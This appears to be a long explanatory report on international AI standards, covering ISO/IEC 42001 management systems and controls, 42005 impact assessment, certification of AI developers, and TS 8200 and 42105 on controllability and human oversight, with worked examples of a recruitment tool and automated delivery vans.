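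Without waiting for 25704, Márquez Villalta and colleagues built their own model, MMSIA, which rates whole organisations as well as single processes. It uses 24 of the 33 processes and assigns each to one of five maturity levels. The lowest level requires only project planning, implementation and AI data engineering. Risk management and continuous validation are required only from level 3, so an organisation could reach level 2 without checking whether its deployed models still work. MMSIA also leaves out operation, maintenance and disposal, so in the lender's case it would cover the discovery of drift but not the maintenance process that corrects it.

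When the researchers presented MMSIA in 2025, they were still testing it at a Spanish AI company. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of a later paper on MMSIA, describes a case study of a car-industry project that used neural networks to determine a vehicle's behaviour from sensor data. The assessors placed the project at maturity level 1. They found strengths in planning, data engineering and implementation, and weaknesses in requirements, risk management and quality assurance. This profile is plausible for a team of capable engineers with few formal procedures, but it comes from one project.

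*DIP-AI* (Martins, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) used only a small part of 5338, combining elements of it and 12207 with Design Thinking, a method for exploring problems before choosing solutions. It presents a one-page form that helps a business owner, a domain expert and a data scientist choose a problem and check whether the data could support an AI solution. The researchers tried the form with students, then on the records of past industry projects, and finally in a live project with an industrial partner, which later deployed a first version of the product.

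The participants found the form useful and asked for more help in applying it. They were assessing a simplified tool for the first steps of a project, so their answers provide little evidence about the standard's processes for data, testing or monitoring. Neither the car-industry study nor the DIP-AI study compared projects that followed 5338 with similar projects that did not, so they cannot show whether the standard leads to better AI systems.

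## ISO/IEC 42001 and 42005 on what an organisation must manage and assess

ISO/IEC 5338 describes how people engineer an AI system. ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard of December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI: who sets policy, who is responsible for each task, how managers judge risks and how they check whether their arrangements work. It applies to organisations that develop, sell or only use AI, and requires them to assess how their AI systems may affect people and society. ISO/IEC 42005, from May 2025, gives advice on how to do this assessment.

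The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces 42001 without changes. The main requirements, in clauses 4 to 10, share their numbering, headings and much of their wording with ISO's other management system standards, such as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. A company that already follows one of those can extend its existing policies, audits and reviews to AI.

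### What clauses 4 to 10 require

Under clause 4 of ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation determines what could affect its management of AI, such as laws and contracts, and whether climate change is relevant. It identifies its roles, which it can describe using the vocabulary in ISO/IEC 22989, and the people and bodies whose requirements matter. It then decides which activities the management system covers and documents that scope. A bank could include its customer service chatbot and leave out its credit models, and the later requirements would then not apply to those models.

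Clause 5 makes top management responsible for the AI policy, the resources and the assignment of roles. The policy must include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system. If the system covers only one division, "top management" means the people who run that division, so the company's board may not be involved.

Clause 6 covers planning, including the assessment of risks and impacts. The organisation also sets objectives for its AI work, measurable if practicable, and decides who will pursue them, with what resources and by when. Clause 7 requires competent staff, evidence of their competence and controlled documents. Everyone who works under the organisation's control must know about the AI policy.

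Clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out its plans, monitor whether its safeguards work and control what it buys from outside. Clause 9 requires measurement, internal audits by impartial auditors and regular reviews by top management. Clause 10 covers failures to meet a requirement. For example, if a company updates a recruitment system without the new impact assessment that its rules require, it must deal with the consequences, find out why nobody noticed, check whether the same thing happened with other systems, and later review whether its correction worked.

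Most of these clauses would suit a standard on almost any subject. The AI-specific parts are mainly the rules on risk and impact in clause 6 and the safeguards in two annexes. SC 42 is preparing ISO/IEC 42003, a separate guide to implementing 42001.

### Risk assessment, risk treatment and the statement of applicability

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which may be good or bad. The organisation first sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. It then identifies risks that could help or hinder its AI objectives, and assesses the possible consequences for itself, individuals and societies. Where applicable, it estimates how likely each risk is. Finally, it compares the results with its criteria and decides which risks to treat first.

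The standard does not prescribe a scale for scoring risk. Suppose a retailer has bought software that ranks job applications. The retailer scores the likelihood and severity of each risk from 1 to 5, multiplies the two and treats any risk that scores above 9. It scores the risk that the software ranks older applicants too low at 3 for likelihood and 4 for severity, which gives 12. Recruiters will therefore read a random sample of low-ranked applications and compare the rankings by age each month. The retailer expects this to reduce the likelihood to 2, and management accepts the remaining score of 8. If the retailer had set its limit at 12, it could have accepted the original risk and still conformed to the standard.

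In 42001, a control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as the recruiters' monthly comparison. After choosing how to treat its risks, the organisation determines every control it needs and checks for omissions by comparing its list with Annex A, which has 38 controls in nine groups. It can also include controls that are not in the annex. It then writes a treatment plan. Designated managers must approve the plan and accept the remaining risks.

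The organisation records its choices in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding controls. According to a note to the definition, the statement shall also reflect all identified risks. The controls in Annex A use "shall", but they bind an organisation only if it has determined that it needs them.

An organisation can justify excluding a control because its risk assessment found it unnecessary, or because no law or other external rule requires it. ISO/IEC 42001 gives these as examples, so other reasons are possible. ISO/IEC 5338 is stricter and allows only irrelevant items to be omitted. Even under 42001, high cost would not justify excluding a control that is necessary for the chosen risk treatment. Management could instead accept the risk untreated, which would make the control unnecessary. Readers of a statement of applicability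 should therefore ask for the risk criteria too.

The retailer's statement might include these entries.

| Annex A control | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.3 Design and development records | Excluded | The supplier designs and develops the software |
| A.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring | Included | The rankings may get worse over time |
| A.7.2 Data for development | Excluded | The retailer does not train or improve the model |
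| A.7.4 Data quality | Included | Badly scanned applications could distort the rankings |
| A.8.3 External reporting | Included | Applicants may want to report unfair treatment |
| A.9.4 Intended use | Included | Managers might use the software to choose staff for promotion |
| A.10.3 Suppliers | Included | The retailer depends on the supplier for the model and its documents |

If the retailer later sends its hiring decisions to the supplier to help retrain the model, its reason for excluding A.7.2 no longer holds, and it has to revise the statement.

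An organisation that excludes a control must still meet any similar requirement in the main clauses. For example, Annex A has four controls on impact assessment, but clauses 6 and 8 would still require an organisation that excluded all four to carry out the assessment and keep the results.

### Controls on the life cycle and data

Annex B gives guidance on each control, nearly all of it worded as "should". The organisation must consider this guidance, but does not have to justify departing from it in the statement of applicability.

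Group A.6 has nine controls on the life cycle. The organisation sets objectives for responsible development and defines the processes to achieve them. If it chooses fairness as an objective, Annex B advises it to build fairness into the requirements, choice of data, training and tests. The organisation may use the life cycle stages in 22989 or define its own, and the guidance refers to 5338 for descriptions of life cycle processes.

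Further controls in A.6 require documented requirements, design records, test criteria and a deployment plan. The deployment control comes closest to preventing the release of a bad system, because the organisation must ensure that "appropriate requirements" are met first. However, the organisation decides which requirements are appropriate. If a system fails its tests, Annex B suggests reconsidering its intended use, how the organisation deals with its effects, or its performance requirements, which the organisation could therefore lower.

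After deployment, the organisation defines what the system needs to keep running. The control lists monitoring, repairs, updates and support as a minimum, but it uses "should", so even these are formally recommendations.

Annex B also advises the organisation to choose performance measures and acceptable values. Its example is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of selected items that are correct) and recall (the share of correct items that the system finds):

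F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the retailer's software recommends 100 applicants, of whom 80 are suitable, and misses another 40 suitable people. Its precision is 0.80, its recall is 0.67 and its F1 score is 0.73. F1 gives equal weight to missed applicants and wrong recommendations, so an employer that considers one worse than the other should choose a different measure. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum score but suggests comparing the system with the process it replaces. The recruiters may have scored higher or lower than 0.73 without the software.

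The last two controls in A.6 concern technical documentation and event logs. The organisation determines which documents users, partners, supervisory authorities and other audiences each need. Annex B suggests including a plan for handling system failures, for instance by returning to an earlier version or turning off features.

Group A.7 has five controls on data: management during development, acquisition, quality, provenance and preparation. Organisations that follow 5338 will already have many of the necessary records. Details of acquisition can include the quantity of data, known biases, earlier uses and copyright. The control on quality is the strictest, because the organisation must set requirements for the data and ensure the data meet them in both development and use. However, 42001 defines data quality by the organisation's own requirements, so vague requirements are easy to meet.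 For bias, the guidance is to adjust the model and data until performance and fairness are "acceptable for the use case".

ISO/IEC 42001 is more flexible than ISO/IEC 5338 for a company that builds on another company's model. The company could justify excluding the provenance control for training data it has never seen, and rely on the supplier controls in A.10. Under those controls, it should obtain adequate documentation and require corrective action if the model performs badly.

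### Controls on information and use

The four controls in group A.8 cover what the organisation communicates to people outside it, and they protect different people. The organisation must give users the information they need. According to Annex B, this can include the system's purpose and accuracy, the fact that they are dealing with AI, and how and when to override the system. It must also plan how to tell users about incidents.

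In the retailer's case, the users are recruiters, and the applicants are people the system affects. The control on user information therefore does not clearly entitle applicants to learn that software ranked them. The control on external reporting helps them more, because it requires the organisation to give interested parties a way to report adverse impacts. Under 42001, interested parties include anyone who is affected by a decision or believes they are. Under the remaining control in A.8, the organisation determines what it is obliged to report to interested parties. If no law or contract obliges it to tell applicants anything, this control does not create a duty to do so.

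Control A.3.3 requires the organisation to have a process for raising concerns about its role. Annex B advises making the process available to employees and contractors, letting them report confidentially or anonymously, and protecting them from reprisals.

Group A.9 applies when an organisation uses an AI system, whether it built or bought the system. The organisation shall define processes and objectives for responsible use. It shall ensure that people use the system for its intended purposes and according to its documentation. Before adopting a system, the organisation can consider the necessary approvals, its legal duties and the cost of monitoring.

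Much of the guidance in A.9 is about human oversight. It suggests that reviewers should check the output and have authority to override it, and that the organisation should ask whether an automated decision is appropriate at all. Reviewers should receive training and understand the system's instructions. If a system causes concern even when staff follow the instructions, the organisation should tell its own responsible staff and the supplier. These controls exist for users of AI, so only using AI is not a valid reason for an employer to exclude them.

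### Risk to the organisation and impact on people

ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on managing AI risk. It adapts ISO 31000, ISO's general guidance on risk management, and 42001 refers readers to 23894 for more detail on objectives and sources of risk. *Why consider AI system impact assessments*, an article from the British technology trade association techUK, labels 23894 "managing bias", but the standard also covers other risks.

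Risk assessment under 42001 starts with the organisation's objectives. It covers consequences for people outside the organisation, but only for risks that the organisation has already identified as helping or hindering those objectives. It could therefore miss a serious harm to outsiders that affects none of the objectives. Impact assessment can identify such a harm because it starts with the people and societies that the system may affect.

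If the retailer's software ranks a suitable applicant too low, the applicant may miss out on a job and its income. The same error may pose little risk to the retailer, because it has other candidates and the applicant may never learn what happened. An impact assessment also covers effects that are certain. If the retailer has already decided to replace two recruiters with the software, the loss of their jobs is an impact.

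The organisation must then consider the results of the impact assessment in its risk assessment. The retailer could, as a result, raise its severity score for unfair ranking. According to the introduction to 42005, in ANSI's preview, understanding these impacts also helps a governing body keep AI in line with the company's values and goals.

Only 42001 requires organisations that claim conformity to carry out an impact assessment. They must define a process for determining the possible consequences of a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse. They must also consider the technical and social setting and the jurisdictions concerned, and document the result. They may share the result with interested parties where appropriate, but need not publish it. A company can meet these requirements with its own method, without using 42005.

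The two documents also define impact assessment differently. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as a process in which the organisation identifies, evaluates and addresses impacts. In the final draft of 42005, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), the organisation only "considers" them. A certified company that found a serious harm and did nothing about it would struggle to meet the 42001 definition.

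### Carrying out an impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42005

Clause 5 of 42005 covers the assessment process, and clause 6 covers what to document. techUK lists eleven stages in the process:

1. document the process;
2. connect it with other management processes;
3. decide on timing;
4. set the scope;
5. allocate responsibilities;
6. set thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses;
7. perform the assessment;
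8. analyse the results;
9. record and report them;
10. obtain approval;
11. monitor and review.

**When to assess.** The organisation decides when and how deeply to assess its systems. The January 2025 final draft suggests considering the law, contracts, the system's risk level and the expectations of customers and others. An organisation may decide to assess only "high-risk" systems, but it should then document how it defines the term and what triggers an assessment. It can use a shorter questionnaire to sort its systems. 42001 has no explicit exemption for low-risk systems, so a certified company would be wise to keep the completed questionnaires as evidence.

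The scope of the assessment can be a whole system or one component that people use directly. If several AI systems are connected, the organisation should consider assessing them together, because a change in one may alter their combined effect. It should also consider its place in the supply chain, because a company that supplies a model to a retailer knows more than the retailer about how the model works but less about the people it will affect.

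The draft of ISO/IEC 42005 says that someone should be responsible for an impact assessment's scope, resources, communication of results and approval. It suggests contributions from research and development, sales, security, operations, legal staff and labour representatives, who should have the right experience and access to information. The list also includes "other relevant interested parties", but it does not name members of the public or the people a system makes decisions about. An organisation could therefore follow the advice without consulting anyone outside it whom the system could harm. Annex B of 42001 recommends consulting researchers, subject experts and users where necessary, but this does not clearly include those people either.

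According to the contents list of the published edition on iTeh Standards, an ISO/IEC 42005 impact assessment record covers the system's purpose, capabilities, and intended and unintended uses. It also covers the data and their quality, the algorithms and models, the place where the system will operate (including its languages), the people it affects, its benefits and harms, and the measures to address them. The standard includes a sample template and an annex that classifies benefits and harms.

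For the retailer's software, a condensed record might look like this. The entries are illustrative.

| Subject | What the retailer records |
|---|---|
| Purpose and capabilities | Ranks applicants for shop jobs but rejects nobody automatically |
| Unintended uses | Choosing staff for promotion or dismissal |
| Data and their quality | Past applications, with few from people over 55 |
| Model | Type and version, according to the supplier |
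| Setting | Shops in two countries, with applications in English and French |
| People affected | Applicants directly, and recruiters whose work changes |
| Benefits | Applicants receive an answer within two days instead of ten |
| Harms | Older and French-speaking applicants may rank too low |
| Failures and misuse | Recruiters may read only the first ten applications |
| Measures | Recruiters also read a random sample of low-ranked applications |

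Annex B of 42001 suggests areas to examine for benefits and harms, and these also work well as a checklist for 42005. For individuals, they include fairness, privacy, safety, health, finances, accessibility and human rights. For society, they include the environment, jobs, elections, criminal justice and culture. The guidance also recommends considering the particular needs of children, older people, people with disabilities and workers.

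The assessor should note who receives each benefit and who bears each harm. In the example, every applicant gets a faster answer, but the errors fall mainly on older and French-speaking people, which an overall score could hide.

The final draft defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the developer or provider did not intend but that can result from the predictable behaviour of intended users. This definition covers recruiters who read only the top of the list. It may not cover a fraudster who uses a voice generator to imitate someone's relative, because the developer probably did not design the generator for fraudsters. An assessor can still record the fraud as an unintended use, which the draft defines more broadly. Annex B of 42001 also advises organisations to analyse how people could misuse a system to harm society.

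The marked-up final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 contains both "potential impacts" and "reasonably foreseeable impacts" as a heading, and the published edition uses the second. This late change could lead assessors to leave out harms that are possible but hard to foresee. The requirement in ISO/IEC 42001 refers to "potential consequences", so a certified company should not rely on the narrower wording in 42005 to exclude an unlikely but severe harm.

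**When to repeat the work.** The organisation should consider a new assessment when there are changes in:

- the system's intended use or its users;
- its data, type, complexity or performance;
- the environment in which it operates;
- laws, contracts or internal policies;
- customers' expectations or the parties concerned;
- the countries or sectors in which the organisation works.

The draft advises completing the new assessment before making the change. An organisation can do this for a planned update, but not for a gradual fall in accuracy or a sudden change in the public's behaviour, which it can only discover afterwards. ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar gap, because it requires new risk assessments when significant changes "are proposed or occur", but new impact assessments only at planned intervals or when such changes "are proposed to occur". After an unplanned change, the next impact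 assessment could therefore be delayed until the next scheduled one. Neither document sets the interval, so an organisation should choose a short one for a system whose performance may shift.

Many organisations already assess privacy, security, human rights or environmental effects. An annex to 42005 explains how to align the AI assessment with these other assessments, so staff need not collect the same information several times. A privacy assessment alone would not be enough for the retailer, because software can handle personal data lawfully and still rank people unfairly.

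### Who audits, and what they check

Auditors from the certification body first review the organisation's documents, including the scope, the risk and impact assessments and the statement of applicability. They then check whether staff do what the documents describe. Certificates normally run for three years, with smaller audits in between and a full audit before renewal.

Auditors collect evidence through interviews, document reviews and system testing, according to *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*, a guide from the audit firm Sensiba. They might test whether an AI system's logs contain what the company's procedure requires, or ask to see the results of the company's own fairness tests. ISO/IEC 42001 does not set a general pass mark for the model itself.

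ISO/IEC 42006 applies to bodies that certify AI management systems. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to bodies that certify any management system. AI audits require special knowledge because an auditor who knows only information security can confirm that a test report exists, but may not notice that the test data differ greatly from real use. Common rules are also useful because clients pay for the audit and may prefer the least demanding certification body.

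Some companies obtained certificates before 42006, the first international standard specific to auditing AI management systems, was published in 2025. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced its certificate in January of that year. Its auditor, Schellman, was accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, so an outside body had already checked Schellman's competence.

In Sensiba's sample wording, a certificate covers the management system that governs a company's role as a provider of AI services or products. The certificate is evidence that the company has defined responsibilities, assesses risks and impacts, and corrects its failures. A customer who wants to know how often a particular model makes mistakes, or whether it resists misuse, needs test results. The statement of applicability shows which controls the company left out.

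### Which AI developers hold certificates

Anthropic's help pages list ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API. Anthropic describes its consumer products on a separate page. A business customer can therefore cite the certificate more confidently than someone with a free account, though the certificate itself is the best guide to what it covers.

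Microsoft's compliance page lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat as the services in scope. Microsoft has also announced a second certification, which covers Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, the service through which it offers models such as OpenAI's. This certification concerns how Microsoft manages the service and is not evidence of how OpenAI trained the models.

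It is less clear whether OpenAI itself is certified. The enterprise products table in OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists three security and privacy audit programmes but not 42001. However, StackPosture, an independent tracker, recorded 42001 certification on 10 June 2026, citing OpenAI's own pages. The table may leave out some certificates. A customer who needs 42001 certification should ask OpenAI for a copy of the certificate and check which products it covers.

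Business software companies have also announced certificates. ServiceNow states the scope of its certificate in a footnote to its announcement. Red Hat announced that its product OpenShift AI had "achieved ISO 42001 certification", although the standard applies to an organisation's management system. Readers could easily take Red Hat's wording to mean that an auditor had approved the product.

Anaplan, a software company, also names Amazon Web Services, Snowflake and KPMG Australia as certified. It says few companies are certified compared with the number that release AI features, but gives no total. A total would be hard to interpret anyway, because a certificate may cover a whole company or only one service.

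### Can a certified company sell an unsafe product?

A company's health chatbot might give dangerous advice in one of every 200 conversations, a rate most patients would consider unsafe. An auditor may still find that the company conforms to 42001 if it has measured this rate, its risk criteria permit it, the responsible managers have accepted it in writing, and the rest of the management system is in order.

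This is possible because the company sets its own criteria and the standard sets no maximum error rate. A narrow scope can have a similar effect if it excludes the dangerous product. Auditors also examine samples, so they may miss a problem. The definition of a control includes a note that controls may not always have the intended effect. On this view, a certificate could make matters worse by making customers more confident in the product than they should be.

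ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to govern the organisation. According to its introduction, a conforming organisation can produce evidence of its responsibility and accountability, and the standard deliberately avoids specific guidance on management processes. As with 5338, no single minimum accuracy would suit every kind of system. AI products also change often, and a test result applies to only one version. A good management system should ensure that someone tests the next version too.

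The requirements are also stricter than the example suggests. A company does not conform if it breaks its own limits or does nothing after discovering that a control has failed. Its policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, including legal ones, so it cannot treat breaking the law as an acceptable risk. ISO/IEC 42001 is weakest where the company's criteria are too lenient or its assessments miss the harm.

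The reply explains convincingly what 42001 is for, but people can still misread certificates, and suppliers contribute to that problem. Microsoft's announcement presents its certification as independent validation that its models and Security Copilot "prioritize responsible innovation". A buyer may take this as a judgement on the models' behaviour, although the audit concerned how Microsoft manages them.

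Whether certification leads to safer products is a separate question. To answer it, researchers would need to compare incidents at certified and uncertified companies with similar products, and allow for the possibility that careful companies are more likely to seek certification.

Certifying an AI system itself would require a different scheme, with tests and limits suited to the system's use. In August 2024, the Bureau of Indian Standards listed an international ballot on a proposal for ISO/IEC 25336, which would provide a framework and guidance for developing such schemes. Its title suggests that scheme designers would still have to decide how safe a chatbot or a recruitment system needs to be.

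## ISO/IEC TS 8200 and 42105 on human control and oversight

Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 advises organisations to give reviewers the authority to override an AI system. This authority helps only if the system can carry out the reviewer's instruction and the reviewer learns of the problem in time. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a Technical Specification from April 2024, covers how to build a system so that someone can intervene in it. ISO/IEC 42105, still a draft in the summer of 2026, gives guidance on how people should oversee AI systems.

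### What makes a system controllable

ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), defines controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning. The controller can be an authorised person or "another external agent", such as a separate program that halts a share-trading system, without human supervision, whenever losses reach a limit. TS 8200 treats an AI system with control functions as two joined systems, one that performs the AI task and one that controls the first.

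TS 8200 describes controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight, so a controllable system may have no human oversight. A company that cites the document has shown that intervention is possible, but it still has to show that a suitable person is there to intervene.

A system is controllable if it can represent its state to the controller and can accept and execute the controller's instructions, which move it into a different state. Suppose an operator in an office supervises a company's automated delivery vans. A live video feed would meet the first condition, but the operator would also need a way to intervene, such as a stop button, to keep a van from hitting a barrier. The button alone would meet only the second condition, because the operator would not know when to press it.

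The company can build functions specifically for control, such as the stop button, or use ordinary ones, such as giving the van a new destination. Either way, control is effective only if it works as intended, acts on the right parts of the system and has acceptable side effects. For example, a command that stops a van on a railway crossing works as intended but has an unacceptable side effect.

TS 8200 notes that controllability can be important for systems whose methods do not allow full explanation or verification. This is sensible, because a stop button works even if nobody understands the model. But the operator still needs a way to recognise a bad output, and ISO/IEC 12792, TS 6254 and 24970 cover information that can help with this.

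### States, and how a controller observes them

A state is a stage of a system's operation, such as driving, waiting or parked. TS 8200 recommends that designers choose states that are meaningful for the system's purpose, last long enough to test, can be observed by qualified people and can be reached through defined operations. A controller can observe a state by requesting values from the system, receiving signals from it or watching its physical behaviour.

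A safe state neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. All other states, including uncertain ones, are unsafe. A van that has lost track of its position is therefore in an unsafe state, even if it is in the correct lane.

Safety is separate from whether the system works as specified. A van that fails to start is still safe, and a van that follows its route as specified may drive into floodwater. In an example from TS 8200, an AI system wrongly predicts that a loan applicant will not repay, and so blocks the loan. The system has failed, but according to the example it has not necessarily entered an unsafe state. The applicant might disagree, because losing a loan is also an unwanted consequence. Designers have to decide whose consequences count, and an impact assessment can help them decide.

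In the worst case, the system reaches an "out of control state", in which it cannot receive or execute feasible instructions. Possible causes include a broken connection, a defect, a lack of computing resources and a security problem. A remote stop button does not work on a van that has lost its connection, so each van needs its own rule for what to do in that case.

Designers cannot always list every state in advance. TS 8200 acknowledges this for deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, because nobody can fully determine such a model's possible outputs. An operator's screen may therefore show "driving normally" while the van does something its designers did not anticipate. Watching the van's physical behaviour as well as its reported state gives some protection against this.

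### Changing from one state to another

A condition triggers each change of state, and TS 8200 distinguishes sufficient conditions from necessary ones. For the vans, an operator's stop command should be sufficient, so that the van stops whatever else is happening. A command to drive on should be necessary but not sufficient, because the road must also be clear. If the stop command worked only when the van had also detected a hazard, the operator could not stop a van that had failed to detect one.

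To change state, the system first starts the internal operations that the new state needs. It may then be unstable for a period while it adapts, as when a vehicle speeds up, meets more air resistance and adjusts until it runs steadily. An operator who sees odd behaviour during this period may send a second instruction that makes the problem worse.

If the change fails, the system can return to its original state and try again, though this takes extra time and power. The side effects may still be permanent. TS 8200 mentions manufacturing and the processing of materials, where nobody can restore a piece of metal that the machine has already cut. Late correction is less useful when more of a system's effects are irreversible.

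### How control passes between machine and person

A system's control points are the places where a controller can act on it. They can be physical, like a switch, or functions in software. The span of control is the subset of control points that a controller uses for a particular purpose. For example, an operator needs the brakes to stop a van, but also needs the steering and the accelerator to guide it around a fallen tree.

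In a transfer of control, one party releases a set of control points and another takes them over. TS 8200 calls these two steps disengagement and engagement. The transfer does not itself correct anything, since the new controller still has to use the control points. Engagement can include a confirmation to prevent dangerous misunderstandings. Without one, the van might release the steering because it has sent an alert, while the operator assumes that the van is still driving.

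During a transfer, the van may be unable to detect whether the operator has understood, and the operator may not know why the van asked for help or which functions it has released. TS 8200 therefore calls for the transfer process to be designed carefully to remove, minimise or mitigate this uncertainty. Ideally, the transfer also interrupts the system and the controller as little as possible and stays within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, which TS 8200 leaves to the designers.

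### A time budget for a handover

Designers can set a time limit by adding up what the person has to do. A handover succeeds only if:

alert + understanding + decision + action ≤ time available

The time available ends at the last moment when the instruction can still prevent harm, which comes earlier than the harm itself.

Suppose a van detects a barrier 120 metres ahead and requests an instruction from the operator. If it drives at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 20 metres to stop. It covers the other 100 metres in ten seconds, so the operator's instruction must take effect within that time. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the braking distance is 45 metres and the time available falls to five seconds.

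| Step | Slow van, attentive operator | Fast van, attentive operator | Slow van, operator busy with another van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert reaches the operator | 1 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| Operator understands the situation | 5 s | 5 s | 12 s |
| Operator decides | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Instruction takes effect | 1 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| Total time needed | 9 s | 9 s | 16 s |
| Time available | 10 s | 5 s | 10 s |
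| Result | 1 s to spare | 4 s too late | 6 s too late |

The fast van reaches the barrier after eight seconds, one second before the instruction takes effect. The operator is competent, alert and authorised to intervene, and makes the right decision, but the design gives the operator too little time. For the handover to work at this speed, the van would have to detect the barrier from 180 metres away.

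An average understanding time of five seconds is also a poor basis for the design, because people vary. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long 26 drivers in a simulator took to resume control from an automated car when there was no emergency. The times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The drivers would probably have reacted faster to an urgent alert, but a design based on the typical driver would still leave slower ones without enough time.

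The better solution is for the vans to brake automatically when their confidence is low and then alert the operator. The operator then has minutes instead of seconds to respond, although the stationary van blocks the road. This works only where stopping leads to a safe state. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, and a van that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new hazard.

A reviewer can also run out of time when no single decision is urgent. Suppose one of the retailer's recruiters has to review 300 ranked applications in a seven-hour day, which leaves 84 seconds for each, without breaks. If a proper review takes four minutes, the recruiter can complete 105 and has to skim or skip the other 195. The retailer could still truthfully say that a person is responsible for every application, even though that person had not properly reviewed most of them.

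### What control costs, and how to test it

In TS 8200, the cost of control includes the time, space, energy and materials that a controller uses, and any effects on the surroundings. The contents list has separate entries for estimating the cost of control and the cost of transferring it. A company needs both estimates because transfers that turn out to be unnecessary can use a lot of these resources.

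For example, the vans might request help 50 times a day. If each request takes an operator three minutes, that is two and a half hours of work. If the company makes the vans more cautious, they might make 200 requests, which would take ten hours and require a second operator. Most of the extra requests would concern harmless situations, and operators who see many of these may start to dismiss requests without looking. More frequent requests can therefore weaken oversight, even though each one gives a person another chance to intervene.

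The introduction to TS 8200 presents the document primarily as guidance, but clause 7 describes levels of controllability and contains requirements on it, with a separate set for systems that continue to learn in use. A company that claims to follow TS 8200 should therefore say whether it meets those requirements or has only drawn on the framework. Clause 8 covers inception, design and development, including the system's architecture, training data and risk management. Considering control at these stages is important because a company may be unable to add a control point to a finished system without redesigning it.

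Clause 9 divides the checks into verification and validation, and the annexes give examples of how to document the results. Verification includes functional and non-functional tests. For the vans, a functional test might send the stop command in every known state and check that the van stops. A non-functional test might measure how long this takes on a weak mobile connection. The company could set a limit such as one second in 99% of trials.

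A useful validation trial would give real operators a normal workload, present hazards without warning and record how many they handle in time. Tests in which an engineer waits ready to intervene would far overstate that number. TS 8200 also provides for retrospective validation, so the company could use records of real handovers to check whether the nine seconds it assumed were realistic.

### ISO/IEC 42105: guidance on human oversight

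ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, covers human control and monitoring of AI systems. It extends TS 8200 and applies to all types of organisation and throughout the life cycle. Software can be the controller in TS 8200, but human oversight in 42105 requires people.

The most useful part of this scope is the phrase "throughout the life cycle", because it means that oversight starts before anyone operates the system. For the delivery vans, the company would decide at inception which decisions to leave to people. During design it would create control points and alerts, and during validation it would test them with real operators. In operation it would check whether the operators' workload had grown, and re-evaluation might lead it to reduce the number of vans per operator. At retirement, someone has to make sure that no van can still accept old instructions.

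The public catalogue entries describe the scope but contain none of the advice. DIN sells the enquiry draft of the ISO/IEC text from €74.40.

42105 is guidance, so auditors cannot certify compliance with it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists it among the standards under development that could guide tests of compliance with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. A regulator could take questions for such a test from 42105, but would have to find the criteria for passing elsewhere. The European draft standard EN 18229-3 contains requirements as well as guidance, according to CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

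Work on the ISO/IEC project began on 21 August 2023, according to DIN's project record. ISO did not put the final draft to a vote in June 2026, and its July lists include the draft neither among those sent out for a vote nor among the published standards. It was therefore still waiting for a vote on 1 August. Because the vote usually takes eight weeks, ISO could hardly have published the standard before late September. Anyone citing it as a standard in December 2026 would first need to check that ISO's catalogue shows stage 60.60.

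### Controllability as a quality: ISO/IEC 25059

ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) is a quality model, a structured list of characteristics for specifying and evaluating a product. It extends a general software model with characteristics specific to AI, two of which concern intervention.

User controllability, which belongs to usability, is the degree to which a user can appropriately intervene in the system's functioning in a timely manner. A recruiter relies on it to move a wrongly ranked applicant up the list. Intervenability, which belongs to security, is the degree to which an operator can intervene in a timely manner to prevent harm or hazard, for example by stopping a van before it hits a barrier.

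A product can have one characteristic without the other. The recruitment software might let a recruiter correct each ranking easily but give nobody a way to suspend the whole system after a faulty update. The two characteristics therefore make a good checklist for a buyer. Neither definition gives a time limit for "timely", so the buyer has to specify one, and a time budget is a good starting point.

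According to ISO/IEC TS 8200, ISO/IEC 25059 emphasises the interface through which a controller acts, whereas TS 8200 focuses more on the functions that make control possible. A system can have the interface without the function, as when a stop button is not connected to the brakes.

SC 42 is revising 25059. According to ISO, the enquiry vote on the draft second edition had closed by June 2026, but the edition had not been published. The draft's title refers to "quality models", where the 2023 title has "quality model". This change is consistent with a reorganisation of the general software standards in late 2023. ISO/IEC 25010, which used to contain models for both product quality and quality in use, now covers only product quality, and 25019 covers quality in use. The new 25010 also replaces "usability" with "interaction capability" and adds safety as a separate characteristic. A revised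 25059 would need to place user controllability under the new names, and could reasonably move intervenability from security to safety. The draft's title does not show whether the draft makes either change, so a contract that uses these terms should cite the 2023 edition by date.

### Do human overseers correct errors?

All of this assumes that a person who can intervene will notice the system's errors and correct them. The main reason to doubt this is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. An overseer with this bias may accept a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the system did not report it.

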